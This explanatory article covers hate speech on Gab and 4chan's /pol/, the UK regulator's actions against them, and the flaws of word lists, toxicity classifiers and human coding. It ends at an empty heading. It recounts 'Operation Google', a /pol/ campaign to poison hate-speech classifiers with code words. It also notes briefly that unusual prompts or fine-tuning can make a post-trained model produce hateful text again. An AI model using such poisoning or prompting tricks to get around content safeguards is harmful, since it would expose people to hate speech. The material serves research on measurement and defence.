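# Hate speech on Gab and 4chan's /pol/ board, and its effects in language-model training data

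## Gab, /pol/ and how language models learn from web text

Gab is an American social network. /pol/, short for "Politically Incorrect", is a discussion board on the American website 4chan. Researchers who study online hatred have repeatedly studied both since 2016, partly because they remove very little of what their users write and partly because outsiders could download their posts in bulk. Because the posts were easy to collect, they have also ended up in the training data for programs that detect hate speech and for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

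### Gab

Andrew Torba launched Gab in August 2016, a few months before the US presidential election, as an alternative to Twitter that would put free speech first. Gab openly welcomed people other networks had banned. Zannettou, Bradlyn and colleagues (2018) gave the first scholarly description of the site in *What is Gab?*, using 22 million posts made by about 337,000 users between the site's launch and January 2018.

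In that period Gab worked much like Twitter, with voting similar to Reddit's. Users posted messages of up to 300 characters to their followers. Other users could vote each message up or down, and the votes added up to a score for its author. Users lost a point each time they voted a post down, and they needed at least 250 points to do so, so newcomers could reply to posts they disliked but not vote them down.

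According to Zannettou and colleagues, Gab banned only illegal pornography, the promotion of terrorism, threats against other users, and doxing, which means publishing someone's private details. It did not ban hate speech, and it allowed legal pornography if the user labeled it. In 2017 Google and Apple both rejected Gab's app from their stores over hate speech and pornography. Users had labeled only 0.14% of posts as unsuitable for work, but the researchers came across unsuitable posts without the label while browsing, so the figure reflects Gab's loose enforcement of its labels more than the amount of pornography on the site.

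Most people first heard of Gab after October 27, 2018, when a gunman murdered eleven worshippers at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. Shortly beforehand he had posted on Gab, accusing a Jewish refugee charity of bringing in "invaders" and announcing that he was going in. Gab's web host, domain registrar and payment processors dropped it within days, and the site was offline for about a week until it found new suppliers. The gunman's posts are not enough to determine whether Gab made him more violent than he would otherwise have been. Zannettou and colleagues' data end nine months before the attack, so their figures describe Gab before it was widely known.

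### 4chan and its containment board

4chan is older than Gab and has no followers, scores or profiles. Christopher Poole created it in 2003 as an imageboard, a forum where people converse largely through pictures, and Hiroyuki Nishimura bought it in 2015. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) was the first measurement study of /pol/, and much of what follows comes from it.

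4chan is divided into boards by subject. In January 2017 it had 69, on subjects including Japanese culture, sports and pornography. A user starts a thread by posting a message with an image, and is then called the "original poster", or OP. Anyone can reply, with or without a picture, and can refer to earlier posts by number. Users don't need an account, almost all of them post as "Anonymous", and threads disappear after a short time. /pol/ was already very busy in 2016. Between June 30 and September 12 of that year, Hine and colleagues collected 8.3 million posts from about 217,000 threads on the board. Its users started roughly ten times as many threads per hour as users of the sports or international boards.

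Volunteers called janitors, whom 4chan periodically recruits from among its users, do the everyday moderation. They can delete posts and threads, but they can only recommend bans to more senior staff. Hine and colleagues studied the deletions indirectly, using software that listed the live threads every five minutes and later fetched the final copy of each from 4chan's archive. About 6% of threads had no archived copy, and a manual check suggested that janitors had removed them. On /pol/, the median missing thread had reached about 20 posts, while the median archived thread had 7. On the international board, missing threads were shorter, with a median of 5 posts against 12 for archived threads. The researchers offer two explanations. Janitors on a slow board may have time to act before a thread gets popular, and /pol/'s lax policy may let borderline threads gather many posts before they "officially"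 break a rule.

That laxity is at least partly deliberate. People call /pol/ a containment board because it gives users a place for material that is distasteful even by 4chan's standards, and in theory keeps it off the other boards. 4chan's site-wide rules forbid anything that breaks US law and confine racism to /b/, the "random" board, but the racism rule is hardly enforced on /pol/. The containment does not work very well. Hine and colleagues also found evidence of "raids", in which /pol/ users filled the comments of a YouTube video with abuse.

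### Where the two sites stand in late 2026

Gab has been Torba's company from the start. 4chan Community Support LLC, which has a registered agent in Delaware, runs 4chan. Estimates of 4chan's size differ, and *Provisional Decision* (2025), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, cites two sources. 4chan tells advertisers that it has more than 20 million unique visitors a month and that 7% of its users are British, which implies at least 1.4 million people in Britain. The web-traffic firm Similarweb put the monthly British figure between about 265,000 and 360,000 in the year to June 2025. If Similarweb's figure and 4chan's 7% are both right, the worldwide audience would be closer to four or five million. For Gab, the firm figure is the 337,000 users whose posts Zannettou and colleagues had collected by January 2018, which is too old to treat as current.

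4chan nearly closed permanently in April 2025. On April 14, an intruder got into its servers through badly outdated software, copied source code and internal data, and exposed details of moderators and janitors. The site was down for most of the next two weeks. The breach was consistent with Hine and colleagues' description, nine years earlier, of a site that was struggling to stay solvent and relied on unpaid labor.

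By coincidence, Ofcom sent 4chan its first formal demand under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 on the same day, April 14. The Act applies to websites with a significant number of British users, wherever their owners are. Ofcom asked for 4chan's assessment of the risk that users would meet illegal content, and in June it also asked for the company's worldwide revenue. 4chan answered neither request. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), a case page it has kept updating, lists the fines that followed, none of which was for a particular hateful post. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring the requests. On March 19, 2026 it added £520,000: £450,000 for having no effective age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment, and £20,000 for terms of service that did not explain how the site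 protects people from illegal content.

Instead of paying, 4chan sued Ofcom in the United States in August 2025, together with Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment campaigns. Rudolph Contreras, a federal judge in Washington, dismissed the case on September 15, 2026. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he did so on grounds of sovereign immunity, because Ofcom is an arm of a foreign government and had acted as a regulator rather than commercially. Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment's free-speech protections. He noted that Ofcom would probably have to go to an American court to collect, and that 4chan could raise its objections there.

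Ofcom looks unlikely to collect the fines. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), counted 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000. Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament that if foreign courts got in the way, the regulator would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats this as surrender, but Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and Dawes was speaking conditionally. Ofcom can also ask a British court to make internet providers block a site. Griffiths explains that such an order requires a continuing breach, not just an unpaid fine. Ofcom found in March that 4chan's breaches were continuing. Byrne writes of a possible block that his client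 has "already priced that in".

There is less evidence about Gab. The Spectator Australia's *Why does Britain think it can censor Gab?* (2025), an opinion piece published that March, reported that Ofcom had sent Gab a formal demand and threatened it with fines, although Gab has no legal presence in Britain. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025), a reply to a member of the public, confirms that such a letter exists but withholds its second half. The requester wrote that Gab had since withdrawn from the UK, which Ofcom's reply neither confirms nor disputes. Blocking British visitors would not necessarily end Ofcom's scrutiny, because Ofcom (2025) has said that sites that restrict access from the UK stay on its watchlist.

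### Hate speech, toxicity, offensive language and illegal speech

British regulators, American courts and computer scientists mean different things when they talk about harmful posts, and much confusion in the research comes from treating four different categories as one. The examples use an invented people, the Northlanders.

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. Toxicity is how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable a text seems to readers. "Northlanders are vermin and we should drive them out" is both hateful and toxic. "Only an idiot could have written this article" is toxic but isn't hate speech, because it insults the author over one article and not for belonging to a group. "Studies suggest that Northlanders lack the capacity for self-government" is hate speech, but a reader or a program that looks for rudeness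 may miss it because of its academic tone.

Offensive language is a broader and milder category than hate speech, and includes any words that some people would rather not hear, whatever their purpose. "The damn bus is late again" offends a few readers without attacking anyone. Whether speech is illegal depends on the country, not the tone. "I know where you live, and I will shoot you tonight" is a crime in both Britain and the United States if the writer means it as a threat, though it contains no swear word and mentions no group. The sentence about vermin is a harder case because American law protects most hate speech unless it amounts to something like a threat or incitement to imminent violence, while in Britain stirring up racial hatred is an offense. Sites that allow whatever American law allows, as 4chan does according to its written rules and as Gab did with a few exceptions, will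 therefore leave up a great deal that is plainly hate speech.

### How a language model is made

A language model learns from a corpus, a body of text. A large model's corpus runs to trillions of words, most of them collected by programs that crawl the public web and copy what they find. Developers usually clean this text to some extent by removing duplicates, spam and pages in the wrong language, often with filters (rules or classifiers that drop unwanted documents). They then split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

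Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model reads a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 3.0 if it was 0.05. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss, and repeats this process across the whole corpus.

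This arithmetic is the basic reason that training text can affect what a model writes. Suppose a corpus contains a thousand sentences beginning "Northlanders are", and 700 of them continue with an insult. If we count only whether an insult follows, a model that assigns it a 10% probability has an average loss of about 1.64. A model that assigns it 70% has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the model toward 70%. The loss depends only on how probable the model rated the text, not on whether the text is true or decent.

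Real corpora are more complicated than this example because the model uses all the text before the blank to make its prediction. If the insults appear mostly in forum threads and the neutral sentences in encyclopedia articles, the model can learn both patterns and produce whichever fits the kind of text the prompt resembles. A small amount of hateful text could then leave ordinary output unchanged but still lead the model to produce insults when a user writes in the style of the forum. The model can also learn from hateful text who uses an insult and how others react to it, which it needs to know to recognize the insult as one.

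Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Because the model has already learned grammar and general knowledge, fine-tuning can act almost entirely on its style and the opinions it expresses. A set of text that would have little effect in a pretraining corpus can therefore change a pretrained model noticeably.

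Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make a model helpful and well behaved. It normally includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other models score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Commercial chatbots have gone through post-training, so their polite answers are poor evidence of what was in their pretraining corpus. Post-training makes a model less likely to produce hateful text but doesn't necessarily erase what it learned about such text, and an unusual prompt or further fine-tuning can sometimes cause the model to produce it again.

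## How hate speech and toxicity are measured

Researchers cannot read eight million posts, so most figures for hate speech on Gab or /pol/ come from searching the posts for words on a list, running them through a program that predicts how readers would react, or having people label a small sample. A word search measures vocabulary and the most widely used program measures rudeness, so their percentages are not comparable, even for the same posts.

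### Word lists

A word search checks whether a post contains at least one term from a fixed list. The hate-word rate is the share of posts that do. For their study of /pol/, Hine and colleagues used Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of more than 1,000 terms from around the world that indicate hate when someone applies them to another person. They used a language-processing toolkit to find the different forms of each word, so an adjective made from a slur counted along with the noun. They then read through the list and removed a few clearly ambiguous entries. One was "india", a variant of a term that Mexicans use for people of Afro-Mexican origin. Keeping it would have counted every post that mentioned the country as hate speech.

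Searching posts for words on a fixed list takes little work, and anyone with the same list and posts will get the same result. But the search doesn't distinguish between different uses of a word. It counts a post that quotes a slur to condemn it as hateful, along with a joke between two members of the targeted group, who may have reclaimed the word. Hine and colleagues acknowledged that some uses might be ironic, but argued, based on their judgment of the board rather than a measurement, that the vast majority on a board like /pol/ were probably hateful.

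Davey, Miller and Guhl (2023) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research charity, collected 3.1 million public messages from August 2022 for *Hate of the Nation*. Each message contained at least one of 334 keywords. The messages came from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and /pol/ users whose posts carried a British flag. The researchers' software classified only 13% of the messages as plausibly hateful. Many of the others contained a harmless word spelled the same as a slur. A slur for transgender people is also mechanics' shorthand for a car's transmission, a slur for Black people is also an affectionate word for some cats, and a slur for Pakistanis is spelled the same as the Filipino word for "please".

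To check the software, analysts read random samples of the collected messages. They judged 74 of 100 from /pol/ to be plausibly hateful, 30 of 150 from Twitter, 7 of 200 from Reddit, and 1 of 200 from Facebook and Instagram. The samples are small, and foreign-language posts caused many of the false matches on Facebook and Instagram. Still, the keywords identified hate fairly well on /pol/ and poorly on the other sites. False matches therefore inflate the hate-word rate proportionally more on mainstream sites than on /pol/, which makes the gap between them look narrower than it is.

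A correct match can also misidentify the group being attacked. Hine and colleagues often saw /pol/ users use a Jewish term for non-Jews that Hatebase lists as derogatory. Users call each other by it to imply that someone has fallen for Jewish "trickery". A program that sorted posts by the group each slur targets would count this antisemitic usage as hatred of non-Jews.

### Coded language and Operation Google

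Word lists miss any hateful post that contains no listed word. For example, every list of slurs would miss an academic-sounding claim that Northlanders lack the capacity for self-government. Users can also avoid the listed words on purpose, and /pol/ users organized an attempt to do so in September 2016.

Google had just announced machine-learning technology to combat trolling, and Twitter had similar plans. On September 22, a thread on /pol/ called for "Operation Google", a campaign to poison these systems. The plan was for users to write "Google" in place of a slur for Black people and "Skype" in place of a slur for Jews, and to spread matching hashtags on Twitter. If a classifier learned to treat "Google" as a slur, it would flag harmless posts about the company, but otherwise it would miss the racist posts.

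Hine and colleagues were already collecting posts from /pol/, so they could follow the campaign day by day. On September 22, the word "google" appeared on the board at more than five times its normal rate, and "Skype" at almost double. The burst was over by September 26, but both words stayed somewhat more common than before, and the researchers concluded that the words had become part of the board's vocabulary. On the campaign's busiest day on Twitter, its most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of the 3 million tweets in the researchers' sample.

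The campaign did little to distort hate-word counts on /pol/, because users kept writing the two original slurs about as often as before. The substitutes that stayed in use are harder to count, because a word list that includes "Google" to catch its racist uses also counts ordinary mentions of the search engine.

People have more reason to use coded language on a site that deletes slurs than on /pol/. Davey and colleagues found ambiguous posts on most of the platforms they studied, but not on 4chan. On Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, some of the hate took the form of conspiracy theories about minorities. Word lists probably miss a larger share of the hate on sites that delete slurs, which would make the gap between those sites and /pol/ look wider than it is. False matches have the opposite effect, and word counts alone cannot show which effect is larger.

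### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier learns from labeled examples instead of following a list. The best known in this field is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit has run as a free service since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 50 that used it to measure online discussion. A researcher sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective also scores attributes such as insult, threat and "identity attack". Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* adds to the usual definition of toxicity by describing a toxic comment as "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

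Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews and published documents to reconstruct how Jigsaw produced the training examples. Paid crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. Its engineers then trained a neural network to predict the label from the words. The first versions read whole words, so they had trouble with unusual spellings. The version that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API* reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Reading bytes helps it recognize a slur in which a digit replaces a letter, but not a correctly spelled word used as a slur, such as "Google".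 This version was trained on 38 million labeled records, most of them in English.

According to Jigsaw, a toxicity score is the probability that a reader would find the comment toxic. A score of 0.5 should therefore mean that about half of readers would find the comment toxic, not that it is moderately toxic. A mild insult that nearly everyone recognizes as an insult can score higher than a vicious remark that many readers don't understand.

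In most real collections of posts, a toxicity score overstates the probability that a post is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic. Suppose a score were an exact probability for such a set. A score of 0.9 would then mean odds of 9 to 1 that the comment is toxic. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, the odds before reading the text are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 to 1 by 1 to 9 gives even odds, so a comment with a score of 0.9 would have only a 50% chance of being toxic. By the same calculation, a score of 0.5 would mean a 10% chance.

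To turn scores into a percentage of toxic posts, researchers choose a threshold and count the posts that score above it. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to score almost all the /pol/ posts they had collected since 2016, with a threshold of 0.5. They found that 37% of posts exceeded the threshold for toxicity and 27% exceeded it for "severe toxicity", a related score that is less sensitive to friendly swearing. Other studies have used 0.7, often without explanation.

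The choice of threshold can change which of two sites ranks as more toxic. Suppose two sites have 100 posts each. On the first, 30 posts score 0.6 and 5 score 0.9. On the second, 10 posts score 0.6 and 10 score 0.9. The rest score close to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, 35% of posts on the first site and 20% on the second count as toxic. With a threshold of 0.8, the figures are 5% and 10%. Both thresholds are valid, but a study that reports only one doesn't show how much the result depends on it.

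Results also depend on when a researcher collected the scores, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without publishing a list of changes or letting researchers stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which other researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore a well-known set of sentence openings for language models to complete. The text was unchanged, but about 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, reducing the number that counted as toxic by 49%.

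A toxicity score is an even weaker guide to hate speech. Studies that Hartmann and colleagues review found that Jigsaw's Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level, misses implicit hate, and labels some replies that oppose hate as hateful. Some researchers instead use its "identity attack" score, which is closer to a measure of hate speech but is also poor at detecting politely worded hate. Perspective still detected hate speech better in realistic tests than the models that academics had built for the purpose.

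### Who gets flagged by mistake

Perspective makes more errors with some writers than with others. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw's researchers found that it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The training data caused this error. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, part of an online course for programmers, explains that raters had labeled most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender as toxic. People online often mention minorities to insult them, so the model learned to associate the mention itself with insults.

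Jigsaw tried to fix this by listing 51 identity terms and adding Wikipedia articles that contained them to the training data, on the assumption that Wikipedia articles are not toxic. Its engineers then tested the model on toxic and harmless template sentences in which only the identity term changed. Rieder and Skop report that the fix works well for the listed terms. However, it depends on Jigsaw having thought of the right terms.

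Classifiers have a similar problem with African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective and academic classifiers disproportionately flagged harmless posts in the dialect. They also cite evidence that Perspective flags too many posts by LGBTQ people, including posts that use reclaimed slurs, while missing some actual hate against marginalized groups. The cause is harder to establish here because Jigsaw published too little about its raters. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect may have misread it, the instructions may have misled them, or the training data may have contained too few friendly examples.

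These biases affect comparisons with Gab and /pol/. A mainstream site with many Black and gay users will look more toxic than it is, because some ordinary conversation there will be wrongly flagged. On /pol/, where people constantly mention minorities, the same bias would also raise the scores of harmless mentions, though a smaller share of the mentions there are harmless.

### The end of Perspective

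Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. After that, researchers will be unable to repeat old measurements or score new posts on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that developers of later tools can at least compare their results with the old ones.

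The replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify, a free program that researchers can run on their own computers, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it gives swearing a high score whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

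Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models adapted to judge whether text breaks a policy, which the researcher writes into the prompt. This is useful for studying hate speech because the prompt can define hate speech rather than rudeness. However, two teams with slightly different prompts may get different rates of hate speech from the same posts and model.

General-purpose chatbots can do the same job, and people who run online forums are already turning to them. On the support forum of the discussion-software maker Discourse, a user asked whether general language models could replace Perspective and was told that they could. Moderators can tolerate errors that would make a measurement unreliable, though. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers use models with published weights and fixed version numbers, report the full prompt and settings, and rely on human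 labels where they can, but they did not test any of the replacements. A language model that handles ordinary insults well may still misread /pol/'s slang, which researchers can check by comparing its labels with human labels for the same posts.

### Human coding

Human coding starts with a codebook, a document that defines hate speech, gives examples and sets rules for borderline cases. Two or more coders read the same posts and label them without seeing each other's answers. If they agree often enough, they then label a larger sample. Researchers use these labels to estimate the share of posts that are hateful, often with details such as each post's target.

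The amount of hate speech a study finds depends heavily on its codebook's rules. Davey and colleagues settled their definition in a workshop with staff from Ofcom. Under their rules, calling migrants rats was hateful, but calling for a stop to immigration was not. When a post had several reasonable readings and at least one was hateful, coders labeled it "plausibly hateful". This rule helped them agree, but it also raised the count, because some of those writers will have meant the harmless reading.

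Raw agreement between coders is misleading when hate is rare. Suppose two coders each label 10% of posts as hateful at random. Both will label 1% of posts hateful and 81% not hateful, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the actual agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If the two coders agree on 90% of posts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is mediocre. Davey and colleagues got a kappa of 0.86 on a sample of 300 posts, which is very good.

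The main reason to pay human coders is that they can recognize implicit hate. "The new accountant is a Northlander, but he's honest" contains no slur or rude word, so Perspective would have little to detect, but a human reader sees that the writer thinks Northlanders are usually dishonest. A codebook can include categories for such stereotypes, conspiracy theories about a group, and praise for Nazi ideas. Coders who know the board can also tell whether "Google" refers to the company or is code for a racial slur.

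Two coders who agree may still disagree with other readers. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a survey of 17,280 people, who rated comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. Even when all participants agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Such disagreement also limits how well any classifier can perform. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes research in which a classifier's measured performance fell to at most 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect, once the researchers accounted for disagreement among raters.

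Coders also need to see enough of the conversation. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged a higher proportion of comments to be toxic when they had context. This suggests that studies in which coders read isolated posts may undercount toxic ones. Davey and colleagues' analysts often did not know who had written a message or to whom, so they couldn't tell whether a slur was an attack or a greeting between friends.

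The other limit is sample size. If coders read 1,000 posts and find that 10% are hateful, the margin of error from sampling alone is about two percentage points either way. That is precise enough to estimate the overall rate on /pol/, but not to track it from week to week. Where hate is rare, coders may read for hours and find almost none. Davey and colleagues' software detected all the hate in their sample from Facebook and Instagram, but the sample contained only one hateful message.

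### How errors distort a comparison

Researchers can use coded samples to estimate how often a classifier is wrong. Even modest error rates can badly distort a comparison between two sites. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of all others. If *p* is the true rate of hateful posts, it would flag 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) of all posts. If 2% of posts were hateful on a mainstream site and 12% on a fringe site, close to the hate-word rates that Hine and colleagues found for Twitter and /pol/ in 2016, the classifier would flag 6.5% and 14%. The fringe site's true rate would be six times the mainstream site's, but its measured rate would be only about twice as high.

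| | Mainstream site | Fringe site |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of hateful posts | 2% | 12% |
| Hateful posts caught, as a share of all posts | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Other posts wrongly flagged, as a share of all posts | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Rate the classifier reports | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 25% | 69% |

The true rates differ sixfold, but the classifier's rates differ by little more than twofold. Nearly all of the distortion comes from false alarms, which add between four and five percentage points to each site's measured rate. This is a small addition to the fringe site's high rate, but on the mainstream site false alarms outnumber the hateful posts caught by three to one.

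Real data show a pattern similar to the last row of the table. When Davey and colleagues had people check what their software had flagged, the flag was right for 91% of messages from 4chan, 71% from Twitter and 63% from Facebook and Instagram. The software differed between platforms, so the base rate of hate may not be the only cause. But even an identical classifier will look more accurate on a more hateful site, because there is more hate to find.

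If the classifier's error rates are known, subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.05 from each reported rate and dividing by 0.75, the difference between the 80% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate, gives the true rates of 2% and 12%. But classifiers rarely make the same errors everywhere. If the false-alarm rate on the mainstream site were 3% instead of 5%, the classifier would report about 4.5%, and the same correction would give an impossible true rate of minus 0.6%. A sound comparison therefore needs a separate sample of human-coded posts from each site.

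## Hate speech rates on Gab, /pol/ and mainstream platforms

In word counts from the late 2010s, hateful words were about twice as common on /pol/ as on Gab, and about twice as common on Gab as on Twitter. Other methods mostly give the same order, but the gaps vary widely in size, and by some measures Gab hardly differs from Twitter. All the figures for Twitter (now X) predate Elon Musk's purchase of the site in October 2022.

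### One word list, several sites

Hine and colleagues found at least one word from their edited version of Hatebase in 12% of their 8.3 million /pol/ posts from the summer of 2016. Listed words appeared in 7.3% of 1.4 million posts on 4chan's international board and 6.3% of 1.2 million posts on its sports board, both collected starting in early August. For comparison, 2.2% of 60 million tweets contained a listed word, in a 1% sample of all public tweets from September 18 to October 5, 2016.

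Zannettou and colleagues searched 22 million Gab posts from August 2016 to January 2018 for the same list of hate words and found that 5.4% of the posts contained at least one. That is 2.4 times the rate on Twitter and less than half the rate on /pol/.

By this measure, 4chan's sports board was more hateful than Gab, which is hard to believe. 4chan's rules called for stricter moderation of the sports board than of /pol/, and many of the sports board's longest threads were probably running commentary on live games. Gab's twenty highest-scoring accounts, by contrast, included that of Andrew Anglin, who runs a neo-Nazi website.

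The most likely explanation is that the list measures how freely people use slurs, and 4chan users use them freely whatever the subject. The three most common listed words on /pol/ were a slur for Black people, in more than 2% of posts, and slurs for gay men and for people with intellectual disabilities, in more than 1% each. The other listed words were much rarer. Davey and colleagues noticed that 4chan users call each other these words in a way that a member of the targeted group could read as hate speech but the recipient might not. If sports fans on 4chan do the same, a board can reach 6.3% without much hostility toward any group. The list can also miss hostility. The hashtag #BanIslam appeared in 0.25% of Gab posts, and the list would have counted only those that also contained a slur.

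Although the three main figures are based on the same list, several other differences make them less comparable. Nearly every /pol/ post is in English, but the tweets came from all of Twitter, so the Twitter rate is too low if the list covers other languages less well. /pol/ has no repost button, but 37% of the collected Gab posts were reposts, so one popular hateful message could count many times.

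Longer posts are also more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 500 on every site is on the list, and the listed words are spread evenly, a ten-word post has a 2% chance of containing one and a 50-word post has almost a 10% chance. Gab allowed 300 characters when Twitter mostly allowed 140, so Gab's rate may be higher than Twitter's partly because its users wrote longer posts.

The rate on /pol/ averaged 12% but varied widely by country. 4chan shows a flag for the country each post seems to come from, and the share of posts with hate words ranged from about 4% under the flags of Indonesia and several Arab countries to about 30% under those of China, the Bahamas and Cyprus. Most countries were between 8% and 12%. The extremes are unreliable because users can disguise their location, and Hine and colleagues suspected that many posts under the Bahamian flag came from elsewhere.

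BitChute, a video site launched in 2017 as a less moderated alternative to YouTube, has a hate speech rate between those of Gab and /pol/. In *What is BitChute?*, Trujillo, Gruppi and colleagues (2020) collected 854,000 comments on videos posted between June and December 2019. Using the edited word list, which they got from Hine and colleagues, they found a listed word in 10% of the comments.

The hate speech rate for BitChute comments was 10% with the edited Hatebase list and 75% with the full list. The full list had 1,526 terms and the edited one 1,027, although some of the difference may be terms that Hatebase added after 2016. One of the most frequent matches on the full list was "ape". A researcher who used that list without reading it would have wrongly reported that three quarters of BitChute comments were hateful. The 10% is comparable with the figures for /pol/ and Gab only because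 all three teams used the same edited list.

### Toxicity scores

The best-known toxicity figures for /pol/ and Gab differ about fifteenfold, but they use different score thresholds and so aren't directly comparable. Papasavva and colleagues found that 37% of /pol/ posts from June 2016 to November 2019 scored above 0.5. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (Lima, Reis and colleagues, 2018) reported that 2.4% of 983,000 Gab posts scored above 0.9.

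The hate speech rates reported for Gab, /pol/ and mainstream platforms can't be compared, mainly because they use different score thresholds for counting a post as hate speech. In the same Gab data, 8.6% of posts scored 0.7 or more, over three times as many as scored above 0.9.

The Gab sample was also unusually mild. Lima and colleagues started with 12.8 million posts, then dropped reposts, quotes and posts without a user-assigned category such as News or Humor. That left 1.3 million, and Perspective returned scores for three quarters of them. News was the largest category, with 36% of the posts, and many of those were links to articles. Headlines are rarely rude, even when people share them as an attack. By contrast, Papasavva and colleagues scored every /pol/ post that had any text.

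A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Characterizing (Un)moderated Textual Data in Social Systems* (Lima, Reis and colleagues, 2021), allows a fairer comparison. It started with the same 12.8 million Gab posts, removed duplicates, and kept 7.8 million from August 2016 to August 2017. At the 0.5 threshold, 19.4% of these were toxic. The rate on /pol/ was about twice as high, much as it was for hate words, but the ratio is approximate because the two teams may have used different versions of Perspective.

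The 2021 paper also scored 9.1 million English tweets from the same twelve months, and Gab's lead over Twitter was small. The share scoring above 0.5 was 19.4% on Gab and 13% on Twitter, and the share scoring above 0.8 was 6.5% on Gab and 5.5% on Twitter. Because Perspective measures rudeness, a site with a lot of swearing can score nearly as high as one with far more racism.

Lima and colleagues then tried to isolate hate speech with a much stricter rule. A post had to score above 0.8 for toxicity and above 0.5 on a separate Perspective score for attacks on another commenter, and contain a word from a short list of slurs. All three conditions were met by 9,554 Gab posts (0.12%) and 2,392 tweets (0.03%). Based on these counts, Gab's rate was 4.7 times Twitter's, a much wider gap than either toxicity threshold gives.

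These percentages greatly understate how much hate speech there was. Two of the researchers checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts from each site without knowing which were flagged. They agreed that 93 of the flagged Gab posts and 90 of the flagged tweets were hateful, so the rule was rarely wrong when it flagged a post. But they agreed that 5 of the 100 unflagged Gab posts were hateful too, and almost all Gab posts were unflagged. If 5% of all unflagged Gab posts were hateful, the rule missed about 390,000 hateful posts on Gab and found fewer than 10,000.

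The paper reports that the rule caught 97% of hateful posts, but that figure holds only for the checked sample, in which half the posts were flagged. The rate of five in 100 among unflagged Gab posts is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even at 2%, the rule would have missed more than nine in ten hateful posts. None of the 100 unflagged tweets was clearly hateful, which fits with Twitter having less hate speech than Gab, though a sample that size could easily contain no hateful tweets even if the true rate were 1% or 2%.

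Gab and Twitter differed in the kind of hate speech they carried as well as the amount. Among posts that met the strict rule, 56% of tweets contained a gendered slur, compared with 27% of Gab posts. A slur for Black people appeared in 21% of these Gab posts and 9% of these tweets, and a slur for gay men appeared in 24% and 10%, respectively. Total rates hide this difference because the rule counts a vulgar insult to a woman and a racist slur the same way.

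### What human coders found

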